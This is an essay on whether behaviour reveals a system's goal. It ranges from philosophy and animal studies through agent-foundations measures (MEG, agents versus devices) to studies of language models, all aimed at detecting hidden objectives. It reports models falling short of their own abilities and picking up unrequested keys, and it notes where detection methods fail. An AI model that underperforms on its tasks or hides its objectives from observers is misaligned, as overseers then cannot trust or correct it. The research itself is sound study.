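His answer was that the variables in a goal-directed system are independent, meaning the value of one does not determine the value of another. The marble fails this condition because, when a push moves it up the side, the laws of nature fix the force that brings it back. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau tries several readings of the condition and finds a counterexample to each. If the system must have two independent variables, a pendulum on a rubber band qualifies, because temperature changes its length while gravity pulls it down. If it must have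 two independent *restoring* forces, a steel pendulum above a magnet qualifies. Requiring the restoring forces to be coordinated excludes the magnetic pendulum, but it also excludes the kidneys and muscles that keep a mammal's blood at about 90% water, since each responds to the concentration separately.

Nagel later required that the system's own organisation produce the balance between disturbance and correction. His example was the Watt governor, a device with spinning arms that regulates a steam engine. If someone unhooks it, the engine's speed no longer has any lawful connection with the spread of the arms. Bedau replies that the same is true of the marble, because nothing brings it back if someone smashes the bowl. He also argues that complexity alone does not give a system a goal. His example is a pendulum that hangs from another pendulum over an electromagnet driven by a distant waterfall,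 on a rubber band whose length depends on the traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge.

Bedau concludes that the marble has no goal because its return to the bottom of the bowl has no value. Suppose an animal's organ of balance contained a marble-like object in a cup. The object would move exactly as the marble did, but its return to the bottom would be good for the animal, and it would be part of a goal-directed system. If he is right, watching a marble alone could not show whether it had a purpose.

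The proposal implies that a heat-seeking missile has lost its goal if it is still chasing aircraft after the army that fired it has surrendered and nobody stands to gain. That seems odd, because the missile's steering hasn't changed. For people worried about undisclosed goals, the cases that matter most may be ones in which the result benefits no one.

A simpler way to distinguish the marble from the frog is to compare the range of disturbances each can overcome, though this gives a difference of degree. If a small ridge is glued to the side of the bowl, the marble will come to rest against it, as the filings do against the card, because it cannot climb over the ridge to reach the bottom. The frog can swim down to get around an obstacle before it rises. A homing torpedo falls somewhere between the two, since it follows a swerving ship but may run into an island. An observer can measure this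 range without first deciding whether a marble really has a goal.

Scholars disagree about whether there is a fact about which systems are goal-directed. In 1961 Nagel called it an open question whether the distinction between goal-directed and other systems always has an objective basis. He pointed out that physicists before Newton had classed falling bodies as goal-directed. Rajcic and Søgaard go further and hold that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Bedau objects to the idea that goals depend on an observer's interest, because organisms that no one will ever discover presumably have goals too.

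### Goals that nobody reaches

Israel Scheffler objected to the feedback theory by pointing out that knights who searched for the Holy Grail had a goal, though the Grail could not have sent them any signals if it did not exist. A cat waiting at an empty mousehole raises a similar problem. No mouse appears, so there is no success to observe, and the cat's crouch fits the goal of catching a bird just as well as the goal of catching a mouse.

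If a mouse came out, the cat would chase it, and would change direction if the mouse did. We might therefore try to identify the cat's goal by what it would do, but Tugby collects difficulties with this test. Suppose that whenever a mouse appeared, the cat's owner would put down some salmon, and the cat would lose interest in the mouse. The cat would never catch a mouse, though it was waiting to catch one. It would also go for a bowl of cream if one appeared, though it was not waiting for cream. And a bird of prey that always misjudges its strike may only wound its victims in every circumstance anyone tests, even though its goal is to kill them.

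Adding that the cat would catch the mouse *if nothing interfered* does little to help, because there is no complete list of things that might interfere. If "interference" just means whatever stops the cat from catching the mouse, the statement is true of everything. Other philosophers reply that the goal lies in an internal representation, which suits knights better than thermostats. Tugby suggests treating goal-directedness as a real property of some systems that explains what they would do, rather than consisting in it.

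These examples refute a definition based on plasticity and persistence, but they weaken the two less as evidence, because evidence can have exceptions. A bird that misses in the same way every time is possible but unusual. If most birds that reliably wound are trying to wound, then reliable wounding still makes it more likely that a bird has that goal.

### The wasp that repeated itself

Much of the literature on the mind uses a wasp as an example of behaviour opposite to Romeo's. A female digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow as food for her young, leaves it at the entrance, goes in to inspect, then comes out and drags the cricket inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is below, she brings it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. In the usual version of the story, the experimenter did this forty times and she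 never pulled the cricket straight in. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for such behaviour, which looks intelligent but turns out to be mechanical. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the story repeatedly over some thirty years.

*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces the story to its origin. Hofstadter and Dennett took it from Dean Wooldridge, an aerospace engineer who wrote a popular book on the brain in 1963. Wooldridge probably took it from an encyclopaedic work of 1931 by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells. He left out a later part of the same paragraph, which says that an American *Sphex* gave up the routine after several trials.

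The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who devised the test and published it in 1879, had mixed results. After forty trials on one wasp, he tried another colony of the same species, where the wasps were soon no longer fooled. George and Elizabeth Peckham repeated the test in America around 1900. The Dutch ethologist Baerends repeated it later, followed by Walter Teschner and then Jane Brockmann, whose study was the most systematic and used fifteen new positions for the prey.

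| Observer | Wasps | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fabre | *Sphex*, first colony | One wasp repeated the visit 40 times without change |
| Fabre | Same species, another colony | The first wasp dragged the cricket in after two or three trials, and her neighbours sooner or later did the same |
| The Peckhams | One American *Sphex*, on three days | She broke the routine after 4, 4 and 7 repeats |
| Baerends | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Up to 20 repeats, then a change |
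| Teschner | *Ammophila sabulosa* | No more than 3 or 4 repeats |
| Brockmann | 31 American *Sphex* | 12 repeated the visit all 15 times, 10 broke the routine, 5 gave up the search and 4 did not finish for other reasons |

The repeated visit may also serve a purpose, even if it looks mindless to someone who knows only the experiment. Teschner found that some wasps use the visit to turn round inside the burrow, so they can come out head first and seize the prey. Brockmann thought going back in was almost certainly an adaptive response to prey that can get stuck in the entrance.

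The wasp is clearly flexible in other parts of its life. Baerends and his future wife studied a species that looks after several nests at once. On the first visit of the day, the wasp arrives without food and inspects the larva. They put the larvae in plaster nests so they could add or remove caterpillars, and found that the wasp adjusted her deliveries to what she had seen, even into the next day. Her number of trips varied, and the larvae got fed. Keijzer says that no behavioural scientist who has investigated the question would call wasp behaviour completely fixed or completely variable.

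The history shows how people can misjudge whether an animal has a goal when they rely on a monotonous record. The forty identical responses from one wasp were accurate data, but they misled people because the observers who passed them on generalised from one colony to the whole species and from one step of a long routine to the whole routine.

### Rats that press for food they no longer want

Psychologists can test more directly whether a repeated action still depends on its result. They change how much the result is worth and see whether the action changes.

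In *Instrumental Responding Following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind whatever they did. They then made one of the foods repellent by following it with an injection of lithium chloride, which causes nausea. For some rats this was the food they had worked for, and for others it was the free food. All the rats had therefore been ill and had learned to avoid one of the foods before they returned to the lever.

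The lever produced no food in this last stage. If it had delivered pellets, a rat could have tasted one and learned to stop pressing. Without pellets, a rat could hold back only if it remembered that pressing used to bring food it no longer wanted. The rats that had come to dislike the food they worked for pressed less than those that had come to dislike the free food, so the rats had been pressing to get the food.

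In *Variations in the Sensitivity of Instrumental Responding to Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams (1982) had some rats earn food with 100 presses and others with 500. After 100 presses, rats that had acquired an aversion to the food pressed less than control rats that had not. After 500, the aversion made no reliable difference to how much the rats pressed, although they also disliked the food.

Psychologists call this a habit. Early in training, the rat presses the lever because pressing brings food that it wants. With enough repetition, the sight of the lever triggers the press directly, and the value of the food no longer helps explain it. Under the definition of an objective as a result that helps explain the behaviour, the food was the rat's objective after 100 presses but not after 500, at least for this action.

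Lever-press counts from training alone could not have revealed the change, because both groups pressed in the same way for the same pellets. If anything, the rats whose pressing no longer depended on its goal had the longer and more monotonous record. This is a problem for the view that a narrow repertoire reveals a purpose, because extreme repetition is one of the conditions that can produce purposeless behaviour. Repetition may also keep an office routine going after everyone has forgotten the original reason for it.

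The number of repetitions isn't a reliable sign of habit either. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits: Five Failures in Experimental Habit Induction* (de Wit and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to produce the effect of long training in people. To find out whether an action still serves a goal, one has to change the value of its result and see whether the behaviour changes.

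### The test for the controlled variable

Devaluation tests a goal that the experimenter already has in mind. William T. Powers, an American control engineer, wanted a method for finding out what the goal was. In *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973) he argued that organisms act so as to keep certain things they perceive close to preferred values, and he proposed a test to find out which things. It goes as follows:

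1. Propose a variable that the system may be holding steady.
2. Work out how much some disturbance would change that variable if nothing resisted.
3. Apply the disturbance and measure the actual change.
4. If the change is about as large as predicted, discard the variable and propose another. If it is much smaller, look for the action that opposes the disturbance, and check that the resistance stops when the system can no longer sense the variable.

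Take a heated room, with invented figures. An observer proposes that the heater is holding the air at 20°C. The observer knows the size of the room and the weather, and calculates that opening a window would cool the air by 10°C if the heater stayed as it was. In fact, the temperature falls by only half a degree. The heater in this example adds enough heat to warm the room by 19°C for each degree of shortfall. If the shortfall is *e*, the heater makes up 19*e*, and *e* is what remains of the 10 degrees, so *e* = 10 − 19*e*, which gives *e* = 0.5. Smaller openings give the same pattern:

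| Cooling if nothing resisted | Extra warming from the heater | Actual fall in temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 1.9°C | 0.1°C |
| 6°C | 5.7°C | 0.3°C |
| 10°C | 9.5°C | 0.5°C |

Each time, the air cools by only 5% of what it would have if nothing had resisted the change, which is strong evidence that something is controlling the temperature. The heater's output swings widely while the temperature barely moves, and an observer would have to record both to see evidence of a goal. The evidence also depends on the open window, because in still weather with the windows shut, both measurements would be flat and the heater would look like one stuck at a constant setting.

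The test can also separate variables that usually move together. If the observer holds a lamp to the heater's sensor, the sensor stays near 20°C while the room grows cold. The heater was controlling the temperature at its sensor, and the room's comfort was a side effect of the sensor's position on the wall.

A marble in a bowl shows no control under Powers's test, because a push of a given strength moves it up the side by just the distance that gravity and the slope predict. This result depends on counting the bowl as part of the surroundings. An observer who treated marble and bowl together as the system, and calculated what a push would do on a flat table, would find plenty of resistance. The test gives a clear answer once the observer has drawn the system's boundary, but it provides no way to choose that boundary.

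The test also has practical limits. The observer has to think of the right variable, which is hard if someone has taken care to hide it, and must also be able to interfere with the system. The bot hunters had only records of tweets, so they could not interfere. Even a successful test shows only what the system is controlling when it is tested.

### Narrow results in agent foundations

Researchers in agent foundations, the theoretical study of what makes something an agent, have made the focus on results explicit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), suggested a way to say how strongly a process has steered events. Rank all the possible outcomes by how much the process is supposed to prefer them. Find the share that rank at least as high as the outcome that occurred. The optimisation power, in bits, is

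−log₂ (share of outcomes that rank at least as high)

An outcome in the top half scores 1 bit, and one in the top 1,024th scores 10.

Suppose the heated room was equally likely to settle at any temperature from 0 to 40°C, and that outcomes rank higher the closer they are to 20°C. The room settled at 19.5°C. Only temperatures from 19.5 to 20.5°C rank at least as high, and they make up one fortieth of the range, so the heater scores about 5.3 bits. Without the heater, the room would have dropped to 10°C. Temperatures from 10 to 30°C rank at least that high, and they make up half the range, so the room would have scored 1 bit with nothing steering it.

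The formula contains no term for actions, so a householder who kept the room at 19.5°C by a different method each day, with a log fire, a blanket over the window or a crowd of guests, would score the same 5.3 bits as one who turned the same knob. The score does depend on how the observer ranks the outcomes, and it means little if the observer picks the ranking after seeing the result. A stone in a field would score highly under any ranking that put its exact position first among millions of possible ones. The bits count as evidence only if the ranking comes from another source, such as earlier trials.

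Alex Flint (2020), in *The Ground of Optimization*, defines an optimising system without the ranking, as one that tends to move into a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a much larger set, even if it is disturbed along the way. For example, people building a house may start with different materials, or lose a week to rain or a broken tool, but the system of builders, tools and timber still tends to end up with a finished house. A satellite in orbit follows a repetitive path but is not an optimising system, because if something knocks it into a new orbit, it doesn't return to the old one.

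This is plasticity and persistence again, with the starting points and the targets described as sets. If a system could begin in any of 16 equally likely states and always finishes in the same one, its effective number of states, as measured by entropy, has fallen from 16 to 1. It may have needed 16 different routes to get there. As with the mouse that always heads for the cheese, the range is narrow in where the system ends up.

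Flint accepts that a ball rolling into a valley is an optimising system, whereas Nagel tried to exclude the marble. Flint instead describes ways in which optimising systems differ. One is robustness, meaning how many kinds of disturbance the system can withstand. Another is whether one can separate the part that optimises from the part it acts on, which is possible with builders and a house but not with the ball. A third is whether a small change to the system would give it a new target. A different drawing would be enough to redirect the builders, but someone would have to reshape the valley to make the ball settle elsewhere.

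That last difference complicates the inference to a *fixed* objective. The ball's target is about as permanent as the landscape, but the ball is the example people most doubt has a goal at all. Builders and thermostats are more convincing examples, but a new drawing or a turn of the dial is enough to change their goals.

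## The case for asking whether a goal predicts behaviour better than a rule does

Some philosophers and computer scientists ascribe a goal to a system when the goal predicts its behaviour better than some alternative does, and they measure the strength of the case by how much the prediction improves. The shape of a valley is enough to predict where a ball will roll, so there is no need to suppose that the ball has a goal. But it is much harder to predict what builders will do after rain ruins their timber without supposing that they want to finish the house.

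### The intentional stance

The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose *Intentional Systems* (1971) described three ways to predict a chess computer's moves. An engineer could take the physical stance and trace the currents through the circuits. A programmer could take the design stance and follow the program's instructions, assuming the machine works as designed. An opponent can rarely do either, so she takes the intentional stance. She supposes that the computer has the goal of winning and knows where the pieces are, works out the best move, and expects the computer to make it.

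Predictions based on a goal can be useful without being exact. Dennett (1981) notes in *True Believers* that a chess position usually allows very many legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen have any merit. Suppose a computer has 30 legal moves, and its opponent, assuming it is trying to win, narrows them to six equally likely ones. If the computer plays one of the six, that move was five times as probable under her assumption as it would be if all 30 were equally likely. Four such moves in a row give a likelihood ratio of 625.

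But almost anything fits *some* goal. Dennett's example is the lectern in his lecture room, which behaves as if it wanted above all to stay where it is. He rules out this explanation because the desire adds no predictive power. He already knew the lectern would do nothing, and he chose the desire to match. The same objection applies to an account that posts an identical message every hour, because an observer can predict the next message just as well without supposing that the account wants to post it.

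Dennett also argues that a system's goal becomes more definite as the system does more. A simple thermostat has one sensor and one switch, and the same mechanism could regulate the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. Suppose engineers add a camera that recognises shivering people, and the system also buys fuel from the cheapest dealer and checks the weather stripping. Hardly any job except keeping a room warm would suit that machine. The bot hunters, by contrast, infer a single purpose from a small range of behaviour.

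On this view, an observer can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but whether the stance works is an objective matter. Dennett imagines Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers from physics alone. If they never think of him as ordering 500 shares, they miss that countless other finger movements would have had the same effect on the market. Dennett's real pattern is therefore much like Romeo's, in that there are many ways to reach the same result.

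### Agents and devices

Saying that a goal predicts behaviour well is vague unless we name the alternative it is compared with. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor and Legg, 2018) compares two kinds of description. A device is a system described by a direct rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent is one described by what it optimises. A falling stone is simpler to describe as a device, because a desire to reach the ground wouldn't explain why its path is a parabola. The network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo is simpler to describe as an agent. Describing it as a device takes a long list of arbitrary-looking numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" takes one line. The network only reacts to the current board, so a system can be best described as an agent even if nothing inside it makes plans.

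Orseau and colleagues tried the comparison on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right through a walled grid containing four coloured balloons. For each kind of description they took a weighted average over many candidates, which they call a mixture:

- **Devices.** The triangle's next move may depend on its last move and on what is in front of it (a wall, an empty cell or one of the four balloons). That makes 24 situations and 4²⁴ possible rules, about 280 trillion. In a situation that has not come up before, the mixture gives each move a probability of 1/4. If the triangle has made the same move there three times out of three, that move's probability rises to 4/7.
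- **Agents.** The triangle is trying to reach one of the four balloons. It takes a best next step with probability 1 − ε and some other step with probability ε. The mixture averages over the four goals and over all values of ε, so it covers careful agents and clumsy ones.

They gave the two mixtures equal odds at the start, so Bayes' rule reduces to

P(agent | moves) = P(moves | agents) / [P(moves | agents) + P(moves | devices)]

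Each mixture's score is its negative log likelihood, −ln of the probability it gave to the moves. Lower scores are better, and a gap of *d* between two scores means a likelihood ratio of e to the power *d*.

| Path | Score as a device | Score as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
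| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Heads for one balloon, then turns and goes to another | 64.49 | 30.30 if the goal may change, 92.14 if it is fixed |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

The circling triangle has the most repetitive path, and the comparison favours a device by hundreds of millions to one. Guessing blindly among four moves would score 25 × ln 4, or 34.66, so the goals predicted this path worse than chance. The triangle's behaviour is narrow in how it responds to each situation. A plain count of moves would have missed this, because a triangle going round a small square uses all four directions about equally.

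The meandering trip to a balloon was better evidence of a goal than the direct trip, although it was almost twice as long as it needed to be. The evidence favours an agent by nearly 100,000 to one for the meandering trip, compared with about 940 to one for the direct trip. A simple rule can describe a short, direct path fairly well, but it is worse at describing a long route to a balloon that is hard to reach.

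The change of balloons matters most for the question of a fixed objective. When the agent mixture allowed only one goal per path, it did worse than the device mixture by a factor of about a trillion. Orseau and colleagues then allowed a small chance of a new goal at each step, 1/(*t* + 1) at step *t*, and the same path favoured an agent by about 700 trillion to one. An investigator who tests only for a fixed goal could therefore conclude that a system with changing goals, such as the account that harvests CVs one month and bank details the next, has no goal.

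These figures need some caution because the experimenters chose the triangle's moves themselves, so the results show that the method agrees with their intuitions about a handful of paths. The list of goals was also very short and did not include "It wants to avoid walls", which is partly why the wall-following path scored so badly as an agent. Orseau and colleagues reply that the path no longer looks like an agent's once someone notices the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right".

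A complete version of the method would include every goal and every rule that a computer can express, with less weight for longer descriptions. But a general programming language can express "plan a route to the blue balloon" as a rule, so the rules would include imitations of every goal-directed agent. The advantage of goals over rules could then never exceed a fixed amount, however long the record of behaviour. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising rules that take a long time to compute, which weakens this effect.

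### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues compare a goal with chance rather than with a collection of rules. Their score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), measures how much better one can predict a policy's actions by assuming it pursues a given utility function than by assuming every action is equally likely.

A utility function alone predicts only perfect behaviour, and real systems make mistakes. For each level of success, MacDermott and colleagues therefore take the policy that reaches that level and is otherwise as random as possible. They call such a policy soft-optimal. For a single decision it has the form

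P(action *d* in situation *s*) = exp(β *U*(*d*, *s*)) / Σ exp(β *U*(*d′*, *s*))

where *U*(*d*, *s*) is the expected utility of the action and the sum runs over all the available actions. The rationality parameter β says how closely the policy follows the utility function. At zero the policy is random, and as β grows the policy settles on the best action. Expensive mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. MEG is then

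MEG = max over β of the average of [ln P(action taken) − ln(1 / number of actions)]

and for a series of decisions one adds up the terms.

Take the mouse in the corridor that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, with a utility of +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. Different values of β give different predictions:

| β | Predicted chance of going towards the cheese | Improvement on chance, in nats |
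|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.35 | 67% | 0.15 |
| 0.69 | 80% | 0.19 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.17 |
| 2 | 98% | −0.13 |

The best value is β = ln 2 (about 0.69), where the predicted probabilities match the mouse's behaviour exactly. The average log probability is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores ln 2 (about 0.69), the maximum for a choice between two moves. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, because halving β then gives the same predictions.

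A mouse that always runs *away* from the cheese also scores 0.69, with β at minus infinity. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they want to measure how unlikely it is that the mouse's record with the cheese is an accident. They mention that one could give such scores a minus sign.

### Scoring the mouse that always turns left

MacDermott and colleagues' formula is easy to apply to a mouse that always turns left, although they do not score this case. The mouse moves towards the cheese on half its trials. If a soft-optimal policy predicts a move towards the cheese with probability *p*, the average log probability it assigns to the mouse's moves is ½ ln *p* + ½ ln(1 − *p*). This is highest at *p* = ½, which is chance, so the mouse scores zero.

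Now suppose the observer replaces the cheese goal with a preference for one direction, assigning +1 to left and −1 to right. A very large β predicts "left" with near certainty, so the left-turning mouse scores the full ln 2. The mouse that always finds the cheese scores zero because it turns left only half the time.

| Mouse | Entropy of its moves | Score towards the cheese | Score for preferring a direction |
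|---|---|---|---|
| Always finds the cheese | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Finds the cheese 80% of the time | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Always turns left | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Chooses at random | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |

The entropy column gives the spread of left and right turns overall. Low entropy goes with a high score only in the last column, where the supposed goal just describes the movements. The problem is the same as with Dennett's lectern. "It wants to turn left" predicts the left-turning mouse perfectly, but so does "it turns left". MEG doesn't give the first a lower score for adding nothing to the second, because it compares the goal's predictions only with chance.

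For these four mice, the MEG score towards the cheese equals the mutual information between the cheese's position and the mouse's move. The two measures can differ when the mouse has more options. If the cheese is in one of four arms of a maze and the mouse always enters the next arm clockwise from the cheese, its move depends completely on where the cheese is, so the mutual information is ln 4, or 1.39. But a goal that concerns only whether the mouse gets the cheese can predict no more than that the mouse avoids it. That leaves three arms equally likely, so the MEG score is ln(4/3), or 0.29. MEG therefore distinguishes responding to the cheese from pursuing or avoiding it, which mutual information cannot do.

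MacDermott and colleagues warn that the score depends heavily on which variables the observer chooses. If the utility function can refer to the system's own actions and to the situation, any policy that always responds the same way to the same situation gets the maximum score. So they think scoring a language model on the text it produces would be uninformative. One can always say that the model's goal was to write exactly those words. The same applies to scoring a job-posting account on its posts. A more informative test would use something the posts might affect, such as how many vacancies get filled.

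A low score can also mislead. If the left end of the corridor is warmer and the observer records only the cheese, a mouse that wants to be warm will score zero. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat the score as a measure of how much evidence of a goal a set of variables provides, so a low score doesn't prove that a system has no goal. This makes the score less useful for detecting hidden objectives, because an owner who hides a goal will probably also hide the variable that would reveal it.

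### Searching for an unknown goal

An observer who suspects that a system has a goal, but doesn't know which one, can search for it. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that might be trying to change its users' preferences in some unknown direction. The observer picks the variables the goal might involve, tries many utility functions over them, and keeps the highest score for predicting the recommender's behaviour.

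The researchers tested this in CliffWorld, a simulated grid of 4 rows and 10 columns. An agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. At each step there is a 30% chance that wind pushes it one extra square upwards. It gets 10 points in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 anywhere else. In one experiment, the researchers took policies that follow the best route but make a certain share of their moves at random. They scored each policy against the actual reward and against the best-fitting utility function that a neural network could find.

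| Share of random moves | Score for the actual reward | Score for the best-fitting goal |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 90% | 0.008 | 0.09 |

Both scores fall as the behaviour becomes more random, as they should. But the score for the actual reward is surprisingly low even when 90% of the moves follow the best route. This is probably because a soft-optimal policy avoids serious mistakes more than minor ones, while these policies were as likely to move randomly beside the cliff as anywhere else. If so, an observer who knows the true goal but misjudges how the system goes wrong could barely detect that goal.

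In a second experiment the policies were optimal, and the researchers enlarged the goal from one square to four.

| Squares in the goal | Score for the actual reward | Score for the best-fitting goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

More policies do well when the goal is larger, so doing well is weaker evidence that a policy is aiming for it. The other score stayed high because the agent kept heading for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicted its path better than the reward it was actually optimising. An observer who trusted the higher score would have concluded that the agent's goal was narrower than it really was. Narrow behaviour can therefore mislead, because a system with a broad goal may still tend to pursue it in one particular way.

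The search can also miss the best-scoring goal. With a single goal square, it found nothing that scored as well as the actual reward, and MacDermott and colleagues say that in general it gives only a lower bound on the score. The method also requires running various policies in the environment, so nobody could compute the score from a record of past behaviour alone, such as a file of old tweets.

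### Intermediate goals

Most goals that matter lie some distance in the future, and an observer may have to judge a system before it reaches them. MacDermott and colleagues prove a theorem that helps. Suppose that a system's decisions *D* affect some final result *T* only through an intermediate result *S*, so that once *S* is known, *D* says nothing more about *T*. Then

MEG towards *T* ≤ MEG towards *S*

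The proof constructs a utility function for the intermediate result by averaging the utility of the outcomes that follow it. Suppose an account's owner cares only about money, and half of all clicks on its links earn two cents while the rest earn nothing. Each click is then worth one cent on average. A policy has the same average value whether we count the money it earns or count each click as one cent, so any prediction based on money can also be made from clicks. An observer who never sees the owner's bank statements can therefore still find evidence of a goal by counting clicks.

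MacDermott and colleagues call such intermediate results pseudo-terminal goals, because the system behaves as if it wanted them for their own sake. The theorem makes it easier to detect that a system has a goal, but harder to identify which goal it has. It also leaves open whether the objective is fixed. An account whose goal is money will stop seeking clicks when advertisers stop paying for them, while one whose goal is clicks will keep seeking them. The condition is also strict, because if the owner sells applicants' personal details as well, clicks are no longer the only route to the money and the theorem doesn't apply.

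### Whether a system would adapt

MEG describes behaviour in the circumstances where it was observed, and MacDermott and colleagues say that the score can change if the circumstances do. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) proposed a causal test that looks at other circumstances too. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. Suppose a mouse goes right because the cheese is there 90% of the time. If the experimenter starts putting the cheese mostly on the left and gives the mouse a chance to learn this, the mouse passes the test if it changes direction. A rock that is just the right size to block a pipe fails, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues argue that Orseau and colleagues' method might class the rock as an agent, because it considers only what the system actually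 does. A thermostat also fails, because it would not adapt if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, but a thermostat together with its designers passes. MacDermott and colleagues object that the test gives only a yes or no, and that the answer can depend on which parts of the model the researcher labels as adjustable.

In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) ask whether a system's internal states can be consistently interpreted as beliefs about a world it cannot fully see. Their approach doesn't rely on predicting behaviour. Even a machine with no outputs can have such an interpretation, so a system with no behaviour could still be a candidate for having a goal.

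### Measuring goal-directedness in language models

The grids and corridors in these studies are small enough for researchers to calculate how well every policy would do. Researchers who study language models have to use substitutes for this calculation. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, start from a likelihood ratio. The numerator is the probability of getting a policy by choosing a reward at random and then optimising for it, and the denominator is the probability of getting the same policy by choosing actions at random. They estimate the ratio by training a classifier to tell the two kinds of policy apart.

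In toy environments with ten states and four actions, the most useful clue to goal-directedness was whether a policy stayed in the same state. Policies that often repeated an action leading back to the same state looked less goal-directed. A later check weakens this evidence against inferring a goal from repetition. Xu and Rivera took policies trained to drive a simulated taxi and altered 70 to 80 of their actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The classifiers rated the damaged policies about as goal-directed as before. Xu and Rivera suspect that the classifiers had learned to detect how often a policy stays put rather than whether it pursues a goal.

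The researchers also trained versions of Meta's language model LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems. Some versions received corrections on every token (a word or part of a word). Others received them on only one random token per text, as a rough parallel to a goal that rewards only a few outcomes. A classifier that read the models' internal activations could rank new models by how sparse their corrections had been, even when those models had trained on different problems. This result bears only indirectly on whether a goal explains a model's behaviour, because the classifier detected how the model was trained.

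Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, address a different weakness. A model may do badly at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't try, and most measures mix the two. Their score for a model is

(actual result − result of random choices) / (result if it used its full ability − result of random choices)

In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure the blocks as often as it likes, but each measurement is unreliable. The researchers first tested how accurately the model could estimate the height of one block when that was all it had to do. They used those errors to simulate how tall its towers would be if it estimated heights just as carefully while building. If random towers averaged 15 cm, careful ones 17 cm and the model's own 16 cm (invented figures), the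 model would score 0.5 because its average is halfway between the other two.

In tests run in March and April 2025, most of eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic fell short of their own abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one once. The models ranked in roughly the same order across four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something stable about a model. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little.

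Everitt and colleagues wanted to use the number of measurements a model took as another sign of its commitment to the goal, like the number of times a person will keep trying a puzzle. But weaker models sometimes got stuck in a loop and measured the same block repeatedly. The researchers note that a count can't separate deliberate persistence from habit, and they reported medians to limit the effect of these loops. Their main score also covers only the goal stated in the prompt, so a model trained to keep its answers short might score badly because it was pursuing brevity.

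In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B cross grids to reach a goal square. The entropy of the model's moves rose with grid size and the number of walls. The goal was always the same, so the variety tracked the difficulty of the task. Rotating or reflecting a grid did not significantly change the model's performance, as one would expect if it was responding to the task and not to a familiar layout.

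When a grid contained a key but no door to open, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards it. When two routes to the goal were equally short and one contained a key, the model took the route with the key in 67.3% of runs. A utility function that gave some value to keys would probably predict these moves better than one that rewarded only the goal square, although nobody had asked the model to collect keys. Arghal and colleagues also recovered a rough map of the grid from the model's internal activations, with approximate positions for the model and the goal. The model's moves broadly agreed with this map, even where the map was inaccurate.

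## The case that behaviour alone cannot identify an objective

MacDermott and colleagues' score can show that a goal predicts a system's behaviour better than chance, but two very different goals may predict it equally well. Sceptics argue that such rival goals nearly always exist, and that they are especially hard to tell apart when the behaviour is narrow. Much of their evidence comes from inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which researchers try to infer a system's goals from what it does.

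### From behaviour back to reward

In reinforcement learning, a programmer assigns a number, called a reward, to each situation a system can reach, and the system learns a policy that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning is the search for a reward that a given policy would maximise.

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes every reward function that fits a given policy. A reward function fits if the system could never increase its total reward by switching to a different action for one step. This condition restricts the possible reward functions but usually leaves many that fit.

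Suppose a mouse in a corridor of three squares always runs left and then stays at the left end. It earns *L*, *M* or *R* for each step it spends in the left, middle or right square, and a reward one step later counts for 90% as much. Its behaviour is optimal whenever

*L* ≥ *M* and *R* ≤ 0.9*L* + 0.1*M*

If *L* were smaller than *M*, the mouse would do better to step back into the middle. If *R* were larger than 0.9*L* + 0.1*M*, a mouse that started at the right end would do better to linger there. Very different rewards meet both conditions:

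| *L* | *M* | *R* | What the mouse wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | To be at the left end |
| 0 | 0 | −1 | To keep away from the right end |
| 10 | 0 | 8 | To be at either end, with a mild preference for the left |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

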